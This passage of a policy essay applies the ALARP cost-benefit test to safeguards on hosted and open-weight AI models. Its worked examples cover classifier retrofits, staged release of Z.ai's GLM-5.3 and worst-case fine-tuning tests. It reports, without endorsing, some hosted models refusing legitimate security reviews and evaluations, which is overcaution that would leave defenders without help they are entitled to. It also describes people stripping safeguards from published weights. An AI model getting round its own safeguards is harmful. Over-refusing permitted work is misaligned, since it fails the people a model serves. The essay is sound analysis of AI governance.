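If the model stayed in service for one more month, the developer would have to add the classifier, because the £2 million adaptation cost would be spread over more months of protection. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to add it unless the model was due to close within about 17 days. With a factor of 1, the developer would never have to add it, because the monthly running cost is higher than the value of the harm averted.

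A developer that kept announcing retirement six months ahead and then postponing it could refuse to add the classifier each time. Requiring an irrevocable end date, as ONR does, would prevent this. If the developer would not commit to a date, a regulator could assume a standard remaining life, such as eighteen months, which is how long after launch Microsoft normally retires models on Azure. On that assumption, the developer would have to add the classifier even with a factor of 2.

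### Temporary measures and stopping the service

A developer should keep a model protected while engineers prepare a better safeguard. If adapting the classifier took a month, switching off the risky feature in the meantime would avert £0.2 million of expected harm. The developer could restore the feature once the classifier worked.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a similar routine for an AI assistant. The developer sets a limit on acceptable risk and does not launch the assistant if the estimated risk exceeds it. After launch, testers keep looking for ways around the safeguards, including methods that circulate on social media and black markets. Before the estimated risk reaches the limit, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. This routine responds to weakening safeguards. ALARP would also require the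 developer to consider better safeguards even if the existing ones still worked as well as at launch.

Under ONR's guidance, an operator cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. By analogy, a developer whose model posed an intolerable risk would have to switch it off, no matter how profitable it was or how soon it was due to be retired.

AI has no agreed equivalent of the limits that British regulators use to define unacceptable risk. As an illustration, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) mentions a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. Some companies treat a threshold as a reason not to release a model, while others use it to decide which safeguards to add. Capability thresholds alone are a poor trigger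 for retrofits, because an old model's abilities can stay the same while the available safeguards improve.

Companies rarely explain why their limits differ from those in other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% on this point because it found no sign that the company had considered other industries' norms.

A developer that cannot estimate a model's risk well could withdraw it from only the most sensitive uses. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* proposes that, when uncertainty is high, regulators bar AI from particular uses, such as some in healthcare or lending, without waiting for the risk to become critical.

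### Can the test cope with catastrophic risks?

The worked example assumes someone can put a price on the expected harm. Specialists disagree about whether that is possible for the worst risks from AI, and about whether ALARP is useful if it isn't.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan make the most direct case for using ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") in safety cases for advanced AI. They note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm seems infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem because a developer can deploy a model once the cost of reducing the risk further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

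ALARP does not solve the problem by itself. If the harm is infinite, making it even slightly less likely has infinite benefit, so no finite cost can be disproportionate. Taken literally, the test would require every possible safeguard, including never running the model.

Even when analysts put a finite value on the harm from a catastrophe, nobody has the data to tell whether a classifier lowers its yearly chance by one in a million or one in a billion. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people and analysts value each death avoided at £2 million, the harm totals £20 trillion. The classifier would then be worth £20 million a year in the first case and £20,000 a year in the second.

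In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a similar criticism of AI companies' safety frameworks in general. They write that a bridge collapse will not kill a billion people and that engineers can estimate the limits of such a failure reasonably well, while developers of the most advanced AI often cannot do the same for their systems. Ziosi and colleagues add that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, so relying on one may create a false sense of safety. They describe ALARP as an established way to sort risks into bands, but leave open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast.

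These criticisms count heavily against using ALARP to show that a catastrophic risk is acceptable, but less against using it to demand improvements. ONR treats the test as mainly qualitative, and a developer can often see that a cheap safeguard is worth having without knowing the total risk. If a classifier already works on an old model and blocks few harmless requests, the developer can justify switching it on without estimating how many people a pandemic would kill. The decision is harder when a safeguard is expensive and its benefit uncertain, or when the model perhaps should not be running at all.

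Other work supports parts of the approach. *Safety cases for frontier AI* presents an ALARP band as one objective that developers or regulators could choose, and recommends updating a safety case after triggers such as a new jailbreak. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) sets the standard that a system should be sufficiently safe throughout its "entire operational life". It also acknowledges that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases work, even in industries that have used them for decades. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the principle to complex models in safety-critical engineering, which have much narrower uses than a chatbot.

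Feakins and colleagues criticize most AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They want a safety case to run from the start of development until the system's retirement. A developer could then use it to record why each new safeguard was or wasn't added to an old model.

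The European Commission has resisted this kind of weighing before. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recounts that in 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard for medical devices that treated "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a later version, manufacturers in Europe were to reduce risks without considering cost. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop reducing risks, and one consultant advised clients to keep their economic calculations in a separate document. The paper argues for weighing costs openly, since an AI developer can always add one more safeguard. A regulator is also better off seeing the calculation if developers will weigh costs anyway.

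### Do old hosted models deserve any leniency?

One objection to using the test for existing industrial plant is that a hosted model is more like a service. Improving a refinery may require dismantling part of it, whereas an AI developer can change one system and protect every user the same day. The developer also decides when to withdraw the model. On this view, every model on sale should meet the same standard, whatever its age.

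The objection is mostly right about the result, but it does not require a different test. ALARP depends on cost and risk rather than age, so a developer that can protect an old model cheaply gets no leniency. Some costs are real, however, such as having engineers check that a classifier built for one model doesn't block too many harmless answers from another.

The objection is stronger when a developer uses a model's short remaining life as an excuse for not adding a safeguard. A developer with a safer successor ready can often withdraw the old model sooner instead of running it for six more months without the new safeguard. A regulator could reasonably presume that a hosted model should meet current standards and require the developer to prove otherwise, much as British safety law already does.

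### Do frequent upgrades harm users?

Businesses build and test their products with a particular model. If the model changes every few weeks, those products may fail unexpectedly. For example, a hospital's software might stop working properly because a new classifier blocks a legitimate question about drug doses.

ONR expects duty-holders to consider the risk that a safety measure activates when it shouldn't. If false alarms in the worked example caused £0.1 million of expected harm a month, the classifier's net benefit would fall to £0.3 million a month. With a factor of 2, the developer would then have to add the classifier only if the model had at least 20 months left, but with a factor of 10, six months would still be enough to require it.

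It is harder to decide whether to count lost convenience. ONR counts costs that the duty-holder bears, so a customer's wasted time matters mainly if it leads to refunds, support work or lost business. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* favours a broader test of reasonableness that also counts lost usefulness. Its example is a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour, which would prevent many road deaths but make cars nearly useless. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* also counts a model's benefits. The broader test seems fairer for a hosted model, because the model may have millions of users and its developer bears few of their losses.

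Developers can also make upgrades less disruptive by putting new safeguards outside the weights, testing them with a few customers first, keeping safety updates separate from new features, and saving less urgent changes for scheduled updates. A safety case can specify in advance which changes require a new assessment, so that customers have some idea of what to expect. These precautions justify delaying most safeguards by days or weeks, but they are a weak reason to leave a serious flaw open, because attackers can exploit it in the meantime.

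### Would the duty discourage safety research?

A developer that must install every worthwhile safeguard it discovers may look for fewer of them. The *Restatement* raises a similar concern about product recalls. Competition adds to the temptation, because a company may lose ground to rivals if it moves computing power and money from new abilities to safety (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

A company that stopped its own research could not easily plead ignorance, because it would still have to consider methods that competitors and academics discover. But it would avoid the burden of being the first to discover a method, and if every company did the same, there would be fewer discoveries to copy. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving the discoverer extra time to upgrade its older models, provided that the company used temporary measures in the meantime and shared the method.

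A duty based on fixed rules could discourage research even more. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warns that such rules give developers no incentive to go beyond them. LawAI, a legal research institute, made a similar criticism of California's unsuccessful SB 1047 bill, which it said would have held developers liable only for failing to take specified precautions. It argued that developers would do more to advance safety methods if they bore the risk of harm themselves.

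Strict liability is one way to make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Under a draft state law that the Future of Life Institute (2026) published in July, developers of the most advanced models would have to pay for catastrophic harm even if nobody could prove negligence or a defect. They would then have a financial reason to look for better safeguards, because each one would lower the damages they could expect to pay.

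That incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing £100 billion of harm, and its developer is worth £10 billion. The expected harm is £10 million, but the company expects to pay only £1 million, so a safeguard that removed the whole risk for £2 million would look like a bad investment. Under ALARP, the company would have to install it, because the test is based on the full harm and applies before anybody is hurt. A regulator would still need enough access to the company's research to know that the safeguard existed.

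## What can a continuing duty demand for weights that cannot be recalled?

For open weights, a continuing duty can demand a great deal before release but much less afterwards. The ALARP test assumes that a duty-holder can improve what it has already built, but a developer that has published a model's weights can improve only its own copy.

The developer's duty for copies held by others could change in four ways. It could end when the developer loses control of the weights. It could apply earlier, when the developer decides whether to publish. It could pass to the companies that host, adapt or deploy the model. Or it could continue as a duty to use whatever influence the developer still has. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai (Zhipu), say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a published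 model to do harm.

### Does the duty end when control ends?

It seems unfair to blame a company for not doing the impossible. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Someone who removes a model's safeguards is also making their own choice.

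But the developer gave up control voluntarily. If publishing the weights ended the duty, a company with an old, badly protected hosted model could avoid the cost of a retrofit by putting the weights online, which would increase the danger. British safety law also covers risks that a duty-holder can influence, and a developer keeps some influence after release.

Losing control of the weights therefore excuses a developer only from measures that require that control, such as installing a classifier on a stranger's laptop.

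### The price of losing the later fix

A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can never make published weights private again. To illustrate why this matters with invented figures, suppose there is a 5% chance that a serious flaw emerges after launch.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the flaw emerges | 5% | 5% |
| Harm if nobody acts | £1 billion | £1 billion |
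| Share of the harm that later action averts | 90% | 20% |
| Expected harm that remains | £5 million | £40 million |

The difference is the price of losing the later fix:

**5% × £1 billion × (90% − 20%) = £35 million**

The developer has to weigh that £35 million against the benefits of openness before it publishes, because it cannot reverse the decision. That figure would fall to £7 million if the chance of a flaw were 1%, or to £20 million if instead later action could avert half the harm from the open model.

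In ALARP terms, keeping the weights private is a safety measure that removes £35 million of risk. The developer would have to keep them private unless doing so cost more than £70 million at a disproportion factor of 2, or £350 million at a factor of 10.

The ALARP test fits open-weight releases badly, though, because ONR counts costs that fall on the duty-holder, while most of the benefits of open weights go to other people. A company may lose very little by keeping its model private instead of giving it away, so a strict ALARP test could rule out a release that would be extremely useful to everyone else. A fairer test would also count the benefits to other people.

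### What openness is worth

Some of the benefits are for safety, because researchers who have the weights can examine a model's internal calculations, which they usually can't do over a network. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes models, points out that researchers had to study open weights directly to learn how shallow refusal training is.

Defenders also need models that will help them. Axios reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after leading American models declined to help. *open models open harnesses open security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the writer's team asked Claude Fable 5 and then GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of the team's own software. Neither would do the full review, so the team switched models. Safeguards that block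 attackers will also block some defenders, and an open model gives those defenders an alternative.

Organisations can run an open model on their own premises without sending confidential data to another company. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, values that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model on your own machine, but accepts that this also makes a dangerous model harder to deal with. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest reason for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

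Any harm that openness prevents should be subtracted from the £35 million. If defenders used the open model to avert £10 million of expected harm, the net cost would be £25 million. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the actual amount, and Thinking Machines calls the overall effect on security uncertain.

Some of these benefits don't require public weights. A developer can host fine-tuning on its own computers, where it can still monitor customers and close their accounts. Thinking Machines argues that this keeps most of the benefits of openness, though it sells such a service. Hosted fine-tuning would not help a defender whose request the provider refuses.

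### Moving the duty to the release decision

If later fixes achieve little, developers have to take most of their precautions before release. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework takes this approach for open models whose abilities are close to the best available.

Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open release than for hosting. A model that is safe enough on the developer's servers may therefore be too dangerous to publish. On a hosted service, account checks and filters reduce the risk. An open release reaches every kind of user at once, and a skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for unskilled users to download. Under the framework, a model is therefore assessed by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it by fine-tuning, however safely it behaves when released.

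The framework then sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green (broadly acceptable) | Publish the weights with documentation, provided that modified versions would also be acceptable |
| Yellow (tolerable) | Restrict or stage the release, for example by hosting the model or giving access to vetted researchers |
| Red (unacceptable) | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess the model |

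These labels match the three bands that British regulators use for industrial risk. A plant operator can normally stop the plant if a risk turns out to be unacceptable after operation starts. But if a published model moves into the red zone, Tse and colleagues accept that only "ecosystem-level responses" remain, meaning action by platforms, other companies and society at large.

The framework is vague about where one zone ends and the next begins, and it has no numerical limit for open models. Developers are to weigh together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. Two companies could reasonably place the same model in different zones. In their July 2025 report, Özcan and colleagues had already complained that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

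### Testing the worst case

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety tests. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, to learn how dangerous other people could make it. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and released it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards have since appeared. OpenAI had assumed in its test that people would remove the safeguards, so these versions don't show that the test failed.

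Thinking Machines did something similar before releasing its Inkling models. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. These versions did no better than open models that people could already download. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

A worst-case test covers only the methods its designers think of, and people may find better ones while the weights are still in circulation. For example, Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had published in June. Additional training alone raised its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had grown "faster than we expected".

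Someone else with enough skill and computing power could presumably have trained GLM-5.2 in much the same way. A worst-case test in June would have had to anticipate that improvement, which surprised even the company that produced it. Developers who rely on such tests therefore need a generous safety margin.

### Releasing GLM-5.3 in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a few trusted users first and widens it as evidence accumulates. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* has already listed compulsory staged release as an option for the US government, along with monitoring or promoting open models.

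Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios reported that only selected security partners had access during that time, in controlled environments, but SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use it. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

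Z.ai's new safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the training is part of the weights, so a private copy has neither the screening nor the monitoring. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in the article believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia and Z.ai later cited the release as an example in their joint framework, so neither is a neutral judge of it.

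The worked example gives a rough idea of what a delay is worth. If a flaw is found while the developer still hosts the model, the developer can deal with it before publishing. Suppose the flaw is equally likely to emerge at any time in the first two years. With a two-week delay, the developer would catch it about one time in 52, which is worth roughly £0.7 million. With a six-month delay, the developer would catch it a quarter of the time, which is worth £8.75 million. Deliberate testing should find flaws faster than waiting, so two weeks of intensive testing by experts could be worth considerably more than £0.7 million.

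Two weeks is still very little time for defenders. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in other people's software. Somebody has to write a patch for each one, and users can then take months to install it, as WannaCry showed.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the delay as "temporary guardrails" and contrasts it with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. *Media Monitor* reports that in late September Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic sells hosted models, so it benefits from doubts about open ones. But if it was right, Z.ai could do little about the downloaded copies. The model's page has recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 40 derived versions.

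Staged release works best if a bad result can stop the next stage. Before the tests were finished, Z.ai promised to release the weights within two weeks, which must have made it harder to change course. Thinking Machines says its stages need not end in publication, though it has not yet decided what evidence should stop them.

### Should only added risk count?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by comparing them with existing models. On this argument, a new open model does little harm if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. NTIA similarly argued that if other countries keep publishing powerful models, the risks will persist whatever rules the United States adopts.

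ALARP partly supports this reasoning because it measures benefits relative to the current situation. Withholding one model removes little risk if an equally dangerous one is easy to download.

A lot depends on which models the developer uses for comparison. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with closed models as well as open ones, but a closed model may be just as capable and still much less useful to an attacker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. A fair comparison would measure how much help an attacker can get from each model after trying to get round its safeguards.

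The comparison also becomes easier to pass as other models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that the best open model trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. A release that would have added a lot of risk in January may therefore add little by September. Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's standard as a moving target that the company applied without outside oversight.

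Small additions can also build up. Suppose each new open model adds 10% to the existing risk, and each developer compares its model only with the previous release. After ten releases, the risk is 2.6 times its original level, although every developer could truthfully say it had added little. Tse and colleagues want developers to review these cumulative trends periodically and adjust their thresholds. A regulator could also make developers compare each model with a baseline fixed at the start of the year, much as HSE told inspectors to judge competing safety measures against a single baseline.

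A fixed baseline would not make withholding the tenth model more effective, because the other nine would still be available. To control the total, a regulator would have to cover every developer, including those in other countries.

### Duties of those who host, adapt or deploy

A cloud company that runs an open model can add a classifier or close a customer's account, so it can reasonably owe a duty for the copies it runs. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to shift to distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models. They want those who host, adapt or deploy models to have internal safety procedures suited to their role. British employers already have to manage health and safety risks from their own work, whoever made the tools they use.

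This could substantially reduce the expected harm from open release. In the worked example, suppose half the risk comes from people who use the model through cloud companies, and those companies install a classifier that averts 90% of that share. Later action would then avert 45% of the total harm instead of 20%, even if nobody could do anything about the other half, and the expected harm would fall from £40 million to £27.5 million. If nearly all the risk came from attackers with private copies, the same duty would achieve very little.

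Many responsible companies would also struggle to meet the duty alone. A small firm that builds a product on an open model may have no way to find a flaw in it. Products built on the same base model can all inherit the flaw, and each company has to decide separately whether to adopt a fix. Restrictions on use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version of the model, so later users may not know about them.

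These companies depend on the original developer for information. A hospital, for example, will add a filter to its chatbot only if it learns that the chatbot needs one. The developer can remain responsible for telling people what it knows even if the hospital is responsible for its own system.

### Using the influence that remains

A developer that can't reach private copies of its model should still do what it can to reduce the harm they cause, much as a power station operator has to prepare for storms it can't prevent. It can enforce its licence, ask platforms to remove a dangerous version, and publish warnings and filters. It can also test its published models against new attacks to learn what it should warn people about.

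Developers can also look for misuse indirectly. Tse and colleagues suggest studying how people abuse similar hosted models, since people are probably misusing downloaded ones in the same ways. They also suggest monitoring public derivatives and sharing early warnings across the industry.

Some of the most useful measures work outside the model. If companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, a model's advice on making a pathogen becomes harder to use. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for bugs with one of its models. Once a project's maintainers fix those bugs, nobody can exploit them in the updated software, even with a copy of GLM-5.3 that has no safeguards.

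Heavy spending can be justified even when it averts only a small share of the harm. In the worked example, later action averts 20% of the harm from an open model. Once the flaw has emerged and £1 billion of harm is otherwise certain, that 20% is worth £200 million. With a disproportion factor of 2, the developer would have to spend up to £400 million if nothing cheaper worked as well. A £2 million programme of warnings and filters would be worthwhile even if it averted only 1% of the harm.

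An open model has no retirement date, so its developer could not refuse to act because the model would soon be out of service. But a university laboratory or small company can hardly keep testing an old model forever. Developers could announce a support period at release, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require software makers to do. During that period, the developer would keep testing the model and publishing filters for it. Afterwards, it might only have to pass on serious warnings, which costs very little. The period should reflect how long people use open models, but there is still little evidence on that.
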